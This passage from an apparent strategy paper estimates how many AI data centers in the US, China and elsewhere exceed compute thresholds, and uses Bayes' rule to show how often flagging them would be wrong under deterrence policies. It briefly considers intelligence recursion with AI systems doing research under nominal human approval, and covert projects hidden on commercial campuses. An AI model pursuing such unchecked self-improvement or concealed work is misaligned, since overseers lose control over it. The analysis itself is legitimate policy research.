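Horinger may become the second Chinese site above the threshold, since Epoch expected its fourth building to open in late December. The Chinese count above 100,000 H100e is now one, but zero or two would fit the evidence almost as well.

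### Gigawatt sites in Chinese announcements

Press reports describe three Chinese sites of 1 GW or more, which would match the biggest American campuses in power capacity. None is confirmed to have close to that much capacity in operation.

The most advanced is Envision's Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab. Envision, an energy company, announced in early August 2026 that it had commissioned the campus, and trade publications ran headlines such as W.Media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Two gigawatts is the planned size. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) reports that the first phase has a capacity of 120 MW, already allocated to two Chinese technology companies. Epoch AI counts the campus as operational only from November 1, with 118 MW, about 6 percent of the capacity in the headlines.

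Envision's design figure is one million petaflops, or 10^21 operations per second, from up to one million accelerators. That is about 500,000 H100e if Envision is counting 8-bit operations, or about 1 million if it is counting 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. Extending the first phase to 2 GW with the same chips would give about 800,000 H100e.

The second site belongs to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center under construction in Inner Mongolia. The report originated with Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the matter. These chips would fill only part of the wider project, which is planned to consume power on a gigawatt scale.

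Huawei plans to install the same type of chip in a new building at Horinger, where Epoch AI's projections imply that each chip supplies about 0.49 H100e and needs about 1.8 kW of IT power. At those rates, the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's initial installation would need a little under 300 MW and supply about 80,000 H100e. The installation would therefore exceed a 100 MW threshold but fall short of a 100,000 H100e threshold. A full gigawatt of the same chips would supply only about 270,000 H100e.

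In the third report, Tom's Hardware described a 1 GW data center that Z.ai, another Chinese model developer, had powered up using only Chinese chips. The source did not disclose the location, so outside analysts have no site to check against satellite images. If "1 GW" refers to finished buildings with an electrical connection, the report could well be true. Tom's Hardware also notes that China can build a gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

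Chip production suggests how hard it would be to fill a gigawatt site. Horinger uses about 1.5 kW per chip, so a gigawatt of IT power would run roughly 660,000 chips. If the gigawatt included cooling, the site would still need about 470,000. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai could also have bought from other Chinese makers, but a full site would still have taken a large share of the national supply. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* makes a similar point about DeepSeek, that existing inventory could not fill a gigawatt site.

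These reports matter to a trigger based on power because the threatening state must decide which stage of construction counts. If it goes by substations and cooling equipment, it could flag a Chinese data center shell before the building holds many chips. Counting only installed chips would avoid this, but would require information that satellites do not provide.

### Sites outside both countries

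The largest tracked site outside the United States and China is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Epoch AI put it at about 280,000 H100e in June, and the later ranking lists it at 473 MW. The June list does not include an owner or user for the chips.

Several other foreign sites have American users. Microsoft uses a campus in Sines, Portugal, and Oracle owns the chips at another on the Indonesian island of Batam. G42, an Emirati company, owns a campus in the United Arab Emirates that will serve OpenAI. Epoch projected in June that this campus would open on December 1 with about 250,000 H100e.

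A country-by-country count therefore only approximates what each rival controls. An American trigger that covered only Chinese territory would ignore Chinese companies' computing elsewhere. If it covered every site that a Chinese company used, the United States might threaten a building in a third country, possibly without knowing whose work was running inside. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts data center capacity in the Asia-Pacific region outside China at about 15 GW, so many such cases are possible.

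### What companies plan for 2028

Epoch includes a future site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. The next table applies four of the thresholds to those plans. It gives a separate figure for China if Envision, DeepSeek and Z.ai also complete and fill the gigawatt sites described above, although the reports give no dates for this.

| Threshold | United States | China, tracked plans | China, with announced sites | Elsewhere |
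|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | At least 40 | 3 | Up to 6 | At least 3 |
| 1 million H100e | At least 10 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 500 MW of IT power | At least 8 | 1 | Up to 4 | At least 1 |
| 1 GW of IT power | At least 5 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 or 1 |

The five American sites above 1 GW have the largest published plans. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be the biggest at 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle at 1,925, a Stargate campus in New Mexico at 1,750, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 1,632 and Colossus 2 at 1,531. SpaceXAI should finish Colossus 2 in 2027, and the other four have completion dates in 2028. Other American sites probably belong in this row too, including Google's Goodnight campus in Texas and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data center company QTS, which should each have 2 million H100e or more.

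China's tracked plans contain no site above 1 GW; the largest is VNET Bayin, at 700 MW. The announced column gives a range of one to three because the gigawatt figures for DeepSeek's and Z.ai's sites may include cooling and other overheads. If they do, those sites would have about 710 to 830 MW of IT power and would not reach the threshold. Envision's 2 GW site would exceed it either way. A 1 GW threshold is therefore likely to flag sites in both countries once the Chinese projects are complete, but Chinese companies first have to obtain the chips.

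Chinese campuses would take longer to reach a threshold of 1 million H100e. A campus would need about 2.1 GW of IT power with the chips now at Horinger, or about 3.7 GW with the 950DT. Only Envision has announced a site in that range for the near future. VNET is planning three clusters of roughly a gigawatt or more as part of a 10 GW program, but its target date is 2036. For the next two years, then, China could use this threshold to threaten American companies, while the United States would have little or nothing in China to threaten.

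American plans are uncertain. In June Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus to reach about 1 million H100e on October 1, but its estimate for the end of November was 770,000. It also expected the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids to open on November 15 with 990,000 H100e, but two weeks after that date no such site was among the five largest. In October Epoch cut the campus's projected final size from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e after concluding that it would contain a mix of newer and older chips.

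Politics and financing can also stop a project. When Epoch AI reviewed OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites in April, work had begun at all of them. But residents were opposing the site in Michigan, Lordstown, Ohio, had banned future data centers, and OpenAI had pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Microsoft has since taken over that expansion, so it remains in the count of planned sites with a different user.

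The projections are sometimes too low. The June list put Google's Pryor campus at 310,000 H100e and projected no further growth. By November the estimate was 637,000. A government that set a threshold just above the largest plans on record could still find new sites above it.

### How much the count leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the dataset had 86 sites in September and covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The sites in Globaia's copy from that month total about 13.9 million H100e, which implies a world total of about 32 million, with some 18 million outside the dataset. That is enough for 180 more sites of 100,000 H100e, or 1,800 sites of 10,000.

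Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW when complete, with a lower minimum outside the United States. It acknowledges that it has trouble finding smaller sites. The count at 10,000 H100e is therefore a poor guide to how many sites that threshold would flag.

Some large sites may be missing as well. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's Mississippi data centers from the *New York Times*, and says it found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in the same Ohio business park. The search usually starts from publicity, so it works best for companies that advertise their data centers, and a project that a government wanted to hide would be among the hardest to find.

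Coverage of China is thinner. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, which Globaïa's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. At least five of the 99 sites in late November were Chinese, so some of the apparent growth in China comes from better searching. Everlyn and her co-authors tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centers of all kinds, totaling over 24 GW of capacity, compared with 56 GW in the United States. China has more than a fifth of world capacity in their model, but the five Chinese sites have under 6 percent of the IT power in Epoch's dataset.

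The SemiAnalysis article also explains why the Chinese figures are so uncertain, with published estimates of China's total capacity differing by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant of Chinese data centers does not file the annual reports that American regulators require of listed companies. Several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

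Official statistics provide another check. China Daily reported that Inner Mongolia had 315,000 petaflops of computing power in May 2026, nearly all of it for AI. This was about one-seventh of the national total, which implies about 2.2 million petaflops for all of China. The article does not specify the numerical precision. The five tracked sites have roughly 15 percent of the national total if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, which would make the total about 2.2 million H100e, and about 30 percent if it refers to 8-bit operations. The true share is probably lower in both cases, because the five sites' figures are from November and the national total is from May.

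The tracked Chinese capacity is also concentrated in Inner Mongolia. In May, the official figure for the data center parks around Hohhot and Ulanqab was 273,000 petaflops of AI computing. Epoch's estimates for VNET Bayin and Horinger at that time total 164,000 H100e, which would be about 60 percent of the official figure in 16-bit terms. Six-sevenths of China's computing power is outside Inner Mongolia, but the dataset has only two sites there, Wuhu and Zhangbei, with 85,000 H100e between them.

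Those missing sites matter less at the higher thresholds. Cottier and Bye describe searching broadly across China's main data center hubs, then examining several of the largest candidates more closely. They concluded that only VNET Bayin and Huawei Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If they are right, few Chinese sites above 100,000 H100e have escaped notice, and an unnoticed site above 1 million is very unlikely. The main reason for doubt is Z.ai's undisclosed site, which a search of the known hubs could have missed. If it used the same types of chips as Horinger does now, it would need only about 210 MW of IT power in operation to exceed 100,000 H100e.

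## Deciding which flagged sites are false alarms

A flagged site is a false alarm if it does not host a destabilizing AI project, so an analyst needs a definition of a destabilizing project. The writing on deterrence supports at least three definitions, based on a developer's intent, its current work and its available computing capacity. The same site can be a false alarm under one definition and a proper target under another.

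### Three definitions of the target

If the test is intent, a site is a target when someone is using it to seek dominance over other states. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly direct MAIM against any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Their clearest example is a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, an idea they attribute to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They picture the American government sending AI chips to a desert compound, with the stated goal of gaining a strategic monopoly.

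Few projects would state such a goal openly. A company might want superintelligence to sell it, and its government might take control later. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that good intentions would reassure anyone. They argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. If they are right, an analyst cannot clear a site just by showing that its owner means well.

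Under an activity-based definition, a site is a target if intelligence recursion is under way there. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. This definition depends on what a site is doing rather than why, so it is easier to apply in principle, but the evidence is inside the computers. A site that is fully prepared for recursion also counts as a false alarm until the recursion starts.

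The available-capacity definition counts a site as a target if it is large enough to host a destabilizing project, whatever it is doing now. This is the only definition for which satellite images can do much to show whether a site qualifies. But nobody knows how much computing a recursion needs, so the threatening government has to choose a figure. If it chooses the same figure it uses to flag sites, no correctly measured site counts as a false alarm, even though the government is still threatening the same commercial data centers.

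### Commercial use in the United States

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has around one billion users and was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. That year it split its computing roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, R&D took the larger share.

Anthropic spent a larger share on research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40, on revenue of $4.5 billion. These are the latest estimates for the two companies, and the shares may have changed in 2026.

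Most of a company's research computing goes to work other than training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. This other work makes the activity definition harder to apply, because automated researchers would presumably run many of the same experiments.

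Leasing is further evidence of commercial purpose. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Even SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest includes cloud rentals to other customers and, at Google and Meta, the systems that choose which ads people see.

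A lease can also limit what a developer could do with a site. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to switch the chips behind such services to research. It estimates that those chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Under the capacity definition, an analyst would have to decide whether a site "could" host a project if a contract prevents it. A government could presumably override the contract if it wanted the chips badly enough.

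All these shares are company-wide averages. OpenAI could serve customers from one campus and run research on another, or do both on each campus, and the averages would be the same.

### Commercial use and state planning in China

The evidence of Chinese demand is thinner, but it also suggests that AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want larger clusters. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai is on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Its rival Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after launching its Kimi K3 model, saying it wanted to save computing power for existing members.

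The Chinese government is also planning large sites. In February 2022 it launched the Eastern Data, Western Compute program to process data from the crowded east in western regions with cooler weather and plentiful renewable energy. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, compares the program to earlier national projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. The program calls for eight regional hubs and ten data center clusters, including clusters at Horinger, Wuhu and Zhangjiakou, the city that administers Zhangbei. Three of the five known Chinese sites above 100 MW are therefore in places the government had chosen for data centers.

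Some of the uses Hanso describes are mundane. In Changsha, an AI system that runs on the program's computing monitors the hygiene of street vendors selling rice noodles. The city government of Qingyang uses a DeepSeek model for public services. Hanso also thinks the program's computing might support military operations, but he offers no evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

State backing is poor evidence of a secret project in China, because the government also backs ordinary computing. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731 billion yuan (about $108 billion) in computing infrastructure. Projects already in operation account for only 7.46 percent of that. Tom's Hardware describes a draft national plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan over five years on a grid of AI data centers.

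Reports on how two Chinese companies plan to use their sites seem to make false alarms easier to identify. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants its 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia mainly to run models and has no current plan to train on them. Z.ai's 1 GW site is meant for training its GLM models. An analyst relying only on these reports might clear DeepSeek and investigate Z.ai.

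That would be a mistake under the activity definition. A fleet of AI researchers consists of running models, so a recursion could use DeepSeek's chips for the kind of work the company has described. The definition depends on whether the models are answering customers or designing their successors. DeepSeek could also change its mind and train models on the chips, which Huawei designed for more demanding work than inference.

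### Why the uses overlap

Commercial demand is an innocent reason to build a large campus, but it does not rule out other uses. Some of the companies with the most customers are also trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some of the world's most powerful corporations were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" with this aim.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, which might turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how different progress would be if a decade of research took a year or a month. These passages show that the companies take automated research seriously, but not that a recursion has begun or that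 the American government is using either company to seek dominance.

AI does a growing share of research at the leading companies, and as Abecassis argues, progress toward recursion is gradual. Suppose AI systems propose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, while a few people approve the budget each week. This would not be a recursion, because people still have a role. But if they approved everything they were shown, a rival might reasonably see little difference between this and a recursion.

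The hardware does not distinguish training from customer use either. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the same three families of chips, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A developer can therefore assign a group of chips to customers one week and to researchers the next without any change visible to a satellite. Monitoring inside the data center might detect the switch, but a cluster-size trigger does not include such monitoring.

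### Five test cases

The table applies the three definitions to five kinds of site. It assumes that each site is above the threshold and that the government has set its capacity figure at the same level, so the last column is the same in every row.

| Flagged site | By intent | By activity | By capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves only customers | False alarm | False alarm | Target |
| Trains a commercial model | Disputed | False alarm | Target |
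| Colossus 1, leased to another developer | Disputed | False alarm, if used as announced | Target |
| Commercial campus with a tenth of its chips in closed research | Unknown | Unknown | Target |
| Secret state compound | Target, if it seeks dominance | Target once recursion starts | Target |

A site that serves only customers is the easiest to judge, if the analyst can confirm that this is all it does. The main difficulty is that the verdict holds only until the operator changes what the site is used for.

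A site that trains a commercial model is harder to classify. If the analyst judges sites by activity, it is a false alarm, because training a model under human direction is not recursion. If the analyst judges by intent, the answer depends on whether a company's hope that its models will lead to superintelligence counts as a bid for dominance. If it does, nearly every frontier developer's training site is a target. If only a government can make such a bid, these sites are not targets until a government gets involved.

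How a company releases its models may help identify false alarms. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, the internal numbers that make the model work, so anyone can run it. A company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to give a model away, but this is weak evidence because Z.ai could keep a later, more powerful model to itself.

### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 shows how quickly the judgment about a site can change. TPI Media Group reported that the data center was intended for SpaceXAI, then called xAI. Anthropic leased all of it in May 2026 and expected access within the month.

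Anthropic's stated reason for using Colossus 1 was commercial. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company had struggled to meet developers' needs and had imposed aggressive limits on use. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly benefit subscribers to its paid Claude plans, and it doubled the five-hour limits on its programming tool, Claude Code. If Anthropic uses the site to serve these customers, Colossus 1 is a false alarm by activity.

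The intent definition requires the analyst to decide whose intent matters. SpaceXAI owns the chips and develops its own frontier models, but Anthropic decides what runs on the chips. The user's aims seem more relevant than the owner's, so an analyst who investigated SpaceXAI in April would have had to start again with Anthropic in June.

The lease may also help research at other sites, because Anthropic can free chips there by moving customers to Colossus 1. A data center that serves only customers could thus support a recursion hundreds of kilometers away. It would still be a false alarm, because it would not host the recursion, but disabling it might slow the recursion by forcing the company to move customers back onto the freed chips.

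### A tenth of the largest campus

Many commercial campuses could resemble the fourth case, in which a company uses most of its chips to serve customers and reserves a small share for research that outsiders don't know about. Colossus 2 shows how large that share could be, although no one has reported such an arrangement there. A tenth of its 1.475 million H100e is 147,500, more than the estimated capacity of any known site in China.

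The amount of work this tenth could do in 90 days follows from the speed of the chips. Developers do much of their training in 16-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak, then:

147,500 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.5 × 10^26 operations

As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of Colossus 2 could match that in 99 days, and could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. According to Epoch AI, no model had reached that level before Grok 3 in February 2025.

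The comparison is rough. Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates of training computation accurate only to within a factor of three, which would give Grok 4 a range of 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The result for Colossus 2 also depends on the precision and speed assumed for its chips. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft agreement, 8-bit operations at half the peak speed, the same chips would perform about 1.1 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

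Developers have disclosed little about their newest models, but informal outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2026 at about 10^27 FLOP or slightly more. On the original 16-bit assumptions, the tenth would need about 200 days to reach 10^27. It could therefore train a model on the scale of the 2025 record in one season, and one closer to the current frontier in well under a year.

A closed project using this tenth would not keep up with frontier training runs for long, since Epoch AI finds that the computation in those runs has grown about fivefold a year. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, seventeen times as many as the project would have. But the project could start without a giant training run by copying a model the company had already trained for customers and using the chips to have that model do research.

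Dividing the 147,500 H100e among the 10,000 AI researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration would give each about 15 H100e, leaving none for experiments. Whether 15 H100e can run one AI researcher depends on the model's size and required speed. A smaller or slower fleet would leave compute for experiments, so a recursion on a tenth of the campus is still possible. The calculation does not show that one is likely, because the closed research could equally concern a new product or model safety.

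An outsider would have trouble noticing the change. A tenth of the campus's IT power is about 125 MW, and a data center's consumption varies anyway. A satellite measuring heat might record a small rise, but a busy week for customers could cause the same rise. The analyst would know that the campus exceeded the threshold but would have no basis for deciding whether the flag was false.

If a recursion were running on a tenth of a campus's chips while the rest served customers, the whole campus would count as correctly flagged. Counting false alarms by site therefore leaves out some of the harm to commerce, because an attack on the campus's power supply would shut down the customers' chips too.

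### A secret state compound

The desert compound that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be easy to classify because its government has announced the goal. A government that wanted secrecy would more likely call the compound an ordinary data center or not describe it at all. The lack of a known customer would be weak evidence that a site is not commercial, since CoreWeave's commercial campus in Denton has no listed user.

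Proof that a state controls a site would not show that the alarm was correct either. The armed forces might use a closed compound to plan operations or analyze intelligence, which would worry a rival but would not be a bid for dominance or a recursion. An analyst who counted every military cluster as a target would be using a fourth definition, much broader than MAIM's.

If the compound is part of a bid for dominance, the definitions differ on when it becomes a target. Under the intent definition, it is a target from the day the government commits to the plan, perhaps years before there is a building to photograph. Under the capacity definition, it becomes a target when enough chips are in operation. Under the activity definition, it remains a false alarm while its staff train the first model, and becomes a target only when AI systems take over the research.

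The compound might also be too small to flag. If it had 90,000 H100e, a trigger set at 100,000 would miss a recursion running there, but would flag a commercial campus with 110,000 H100e that was used only to answer customers' queries.

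## Calculating how often a flag would be right

A cluster-size trigger's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. It depends mostly on the base rate, which is the share of large AI clusters that host a destabilizing AI project. Nobody knows this base rate, but a hypothetical case shows how strongly it affects precision.

### A hypothetical case with 40 sites

Suppose that 40 sites in a rival country exceed a threshold and that one of them hosts a destabilizing AI project, judged by intent or activity. The trigger flags all 40 sites, so a flag is right 1 time in 40, a precision of 2.5 percent. Forty is a realistic number of flags for a low threshold applied to the United States, but the number of destabilizing projects is purely an assumption.

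Suppose the threatening state also applies a second test to each flagged site. Of the sites that host a project, 90 percent test positive, as do 5 percent of the innocent ones. On average, 0.9 sites with a project and 1.95 innocent sites (5 percent of the 39 innocent sites) will test positive. The chance that a site that tests positive hosts the project is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1.95), or about 32 percent, even though the test is right at least 90 percent of the time about both kinds of site.

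Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the test flags a real project than an innocent site, here 90 ÷ 5 = 18. The odds before the test are 1 to 39, and multiplying them by 18 gives odds of 18 to 39, which is again a probability of about 32 percent.

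Catching more real projects would hardly improve this figure. A test that caught every real project would have a precision of 34 percent, while halving the rate of wrongful accusations to 2.5 percent would raise precision to 48 percent. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, similarly concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well software can detect break-ins to computer systems, because real attacks are rare.

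To reach 90 percent precision, the second test could wrongly flag only about 0.26 percent of innocent sites, or 1 in 390. That is stricter than in nuclear inspections, where the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) generally accepts a small false alarm probability, such as 1 percent, when it checks whether nuclear material is missing. IAEA inspectors can also examine a plant's records and take their own measurements, and a false alarm leads to an investigation.

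With a 1 percent rate, precision in the hypothetical case would be 70 percent. The chance of wrongly accusing at least one of the 39 innocent sites would be:

1 − 0.99^39 ≈ 32 percent

This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be. An analyst who misunderstands one type of building will probably misjudge every building of that type. In the extreme case, where all 39 sites share the same source of error, the chance of any false accusation falls to 1 percent, but if the error occurs, the state would accuse all 39 at once.

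### When there may be no project at all

A real government would not know that one of the 40 sites hosted a project. Suppose it believes there is a 5 percent chance that any of them does. The probability for each site is then 5 percent ÷ 40, or 0.125 percent. If the original second test, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, flags a site, the probability that the site hosts a project rises to only about 2 percent.

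Even with the much better test, which wrongly flags 0.26 percent of innocent sites, about 31 percent of flags would be right instead of 90 percent. To get back to 90 percent, the state would need a test that wrongly flagged no more than about 1 innocent site in 8,000.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the same problem in screening government employees for spies. It calculates results for two groups of 10,000 people who take equally accurate lie detector tests. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail are guilty. In a group of employees that includes ten spies, between 0.5 and 5 percent of those who fail are spies. The base rate affected the ratio of false to correct accusations more than either the test's accuracy or the cutoff for failing did.

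The council also notes that nobody knows the true base rate in a screening program. Governments can therefore honestly disagree about AI projects. A government that is sure a rival has a secret project would put the chance that an accused site hosts it at 32 percent, while an ally that thinks such a project unlikely would put it at 2 percent. They could share all their intelligence about the site and still disagree about whether to attack it.

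### Moving the threshold

Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases the risk of a miss. In the National Research Council's example, a sensitive setting catches eight of the ten spies and also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter setting flags 39 loyal employees but catches two spies. Precision rises from 0.5 to 5 percent because the example assumes that spies tend to score higher on the test than loyal employees.

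A higher size threshold may not improve precision at all. Suppose that the one project is equally likely to be at any of the 40 sites, whatever their size:

| Sites above the threshold | Chance of flagging the project | Chance of a miss | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% | 2.5% |

Each increase in the threshold reduces the number of innocent sites flagged and the chance of catching the project by the same proportion. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is one, so learning that a site exceeds the higher threshold doesn't change the odds that it hosts the project. The ratio will be close to one whenever dangerous and ordinary work use sites of about the same size. This is plausible for the largest campuses, since a developer could run either kind of work on the same chips.

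Size would be more informative if dangerous projects needed the largest sites. If the project had a 60 percent chance of being at one of the ten largest, a threshold that flagged only those ten would have a precision of 6 percent. That is more than twice the earlier precision, but the trigger would miss the project 40 percent of the time.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses only among sites that the state can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can entirely rule out a hidden facility even at 100,000 H100e, although concealing one would be difficult. The paper traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and predicts that further tracing will leave about a million unaccounted for. That remainder gives a rough but high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

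### Harmful uses that need little computing

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, January 2026) compared small-scale harmful and ordinary uses of AI. Puri estimated the computing needed for four harmful campaigns modeled on real cases: an email fraud against a company with about 1,000 employees, a network of automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum, the creation of about 100,000 fake nude images, and telephone fraud using a cloned voice.

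Puri, a researcher at RAND, measured how much computation small AI models used to produce each piece of text, image or audio on an Nvidia V100, an older data center chip. Puri then multiplied this by the number of pieces in each campaign to estimate the campaign's total. Ten V100s would cover even the upper estimate for every campaign. Their combined peak speed is slightly more than one H100's, far below the 16 H100e limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

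Puri reports that every harmful campaign needed less computing than any of the five ordinary workloads in the study, which included transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call center, predicting 559 protein structures and training a recommendation system. If so, the likelihood ratio at this scale is below one, and a larger computing budget is slight evidence of innocence.

That ranking looks doubtful for the smallest workloads. The study puts the call center at 10 to 100 trillion operations. But a network of accounts using a two-billion-parameter model to post 50,000 messages of 50 tokens (word fragments) each would need about 10,000 trillion, at the usual two operations per parameter per token. The broader finding does not depend on the exact order. Harmful and ordinary uses overlap so much that a threshold low enough to catch the fraudsters would also flag many businesses and laboratories.

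The study is about fraud and disinformation, so it provides no likelihood ratio for superintelligence projects, which probably need far more computing.

### If a miss could be fatal

Low precision may be acceptable if a miss is bad enough. Arnold describes a state that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for clearer information or attack in the belief that retaliation would harm it less than permanent domination. He argues that a miss becomes an existential threat to such a state.

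American officials have reasoned this way before. In a PBS interview, the journalist Ron Suskind read an account of a briefing two months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when Vice President Dick Cheney considered whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was even a 1 percent chance they were, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". ABC News' *Who's Counting* points out that an even lower probability can justify action, depending on the consequences.

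Decision theory has a rule for such cases, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for computer systems that classify things. A bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much more. Let p be the probability that a site hosts a destabilizing project, C_false the cost of acting against an innocent site, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real project alone. If correct decisions cost nothing, waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Acting is therefore better when:

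p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful attack, the state should attack whenever p exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 percent. In the hypothetical case, p is 2.5 percent for every site, so by this rule the state should attack all 40, although 39 have no part in the project. The same would be true even if the state thought the project had only a 40 percent chance of existing.

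The next table shows how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a wrongful attack, for the rule to support acting on each kind of evidence.

| Evidence against the site | Probability of a project | Act if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone, 5% chance that a project exists | 0.125% | 799 wrongful attacks |
| Size and second test, 5% chance that a project exists | 2.2% | 44 wrongful attacks |
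| Size alone, one project certain to exist | 2.5% | 39 wrongful attacks |
| Size and second test, one project certain to exist | 32% | 2.2 wrongful attacks |

The argument based on the harm from a miss is therefore valid, but it depends on the ratio of that harm to the harm from a false alarm, which nobody can measure. Governments have had to settle similar questions by political judgment. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that when American and Soviet negotiators argued over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban, each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

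#### Better evidence first

Even a government that accepts the 100 to 1 ratio should test the 40 flagged sites before attacking any of them, if it can. If one wrongful attack counts as one unit of harm and one project exists, doing nothing leads to 100 units of harm and attacking every site leads to 39. Attacking only the sites that test positive on the second test leads to about 12 on average, made up of 1.95 from wrongful attacks and 10 from the one-in-ten chance of missing the project.

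This advantage disappears if a miss is harmful enough. Above a ratio of about 370 to 1, the state would, under the rule, attack even the sites that the second test has cleared, because there is still a small chance the test was wrong. It would then attack all 40 sites whatever its analysts found. Cheney said of his own rule that "It's not about our analysis", according to *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books.

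If a tiny probability is enough to justify an attack, the threshold also loses its purpose. A site slightly below it could host a project too, and so could many smaller ones. The state then has no good reason to spare these sites, and their owners gain nothing by staying below the threshold.

#### Retaliation

The calculation for 40 attacks also adds up the harm from each site separately, but a rival would be unlikely to treat 40 attacks on its data centers as separate events. If together they started a war, the total harm would be 39 from the wrongful attacks plus the harm from the war. Leaving a real project alone counts as 100, so attacking all 40 sites would be worse if the harm from the war were more than 61.

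Even an attack on the right site may provoke retaliation, and Abecassis argues in MIRI's essay that sabotage would probably only delay a determined project. If each attack had a 40 percent chance of stopping a real project and did equal harm at any site, a state with the 100 to 1 ratio would break even at p = 2.5 percent. With a lower chance of success, the state would attack none of the 40 under the rule.

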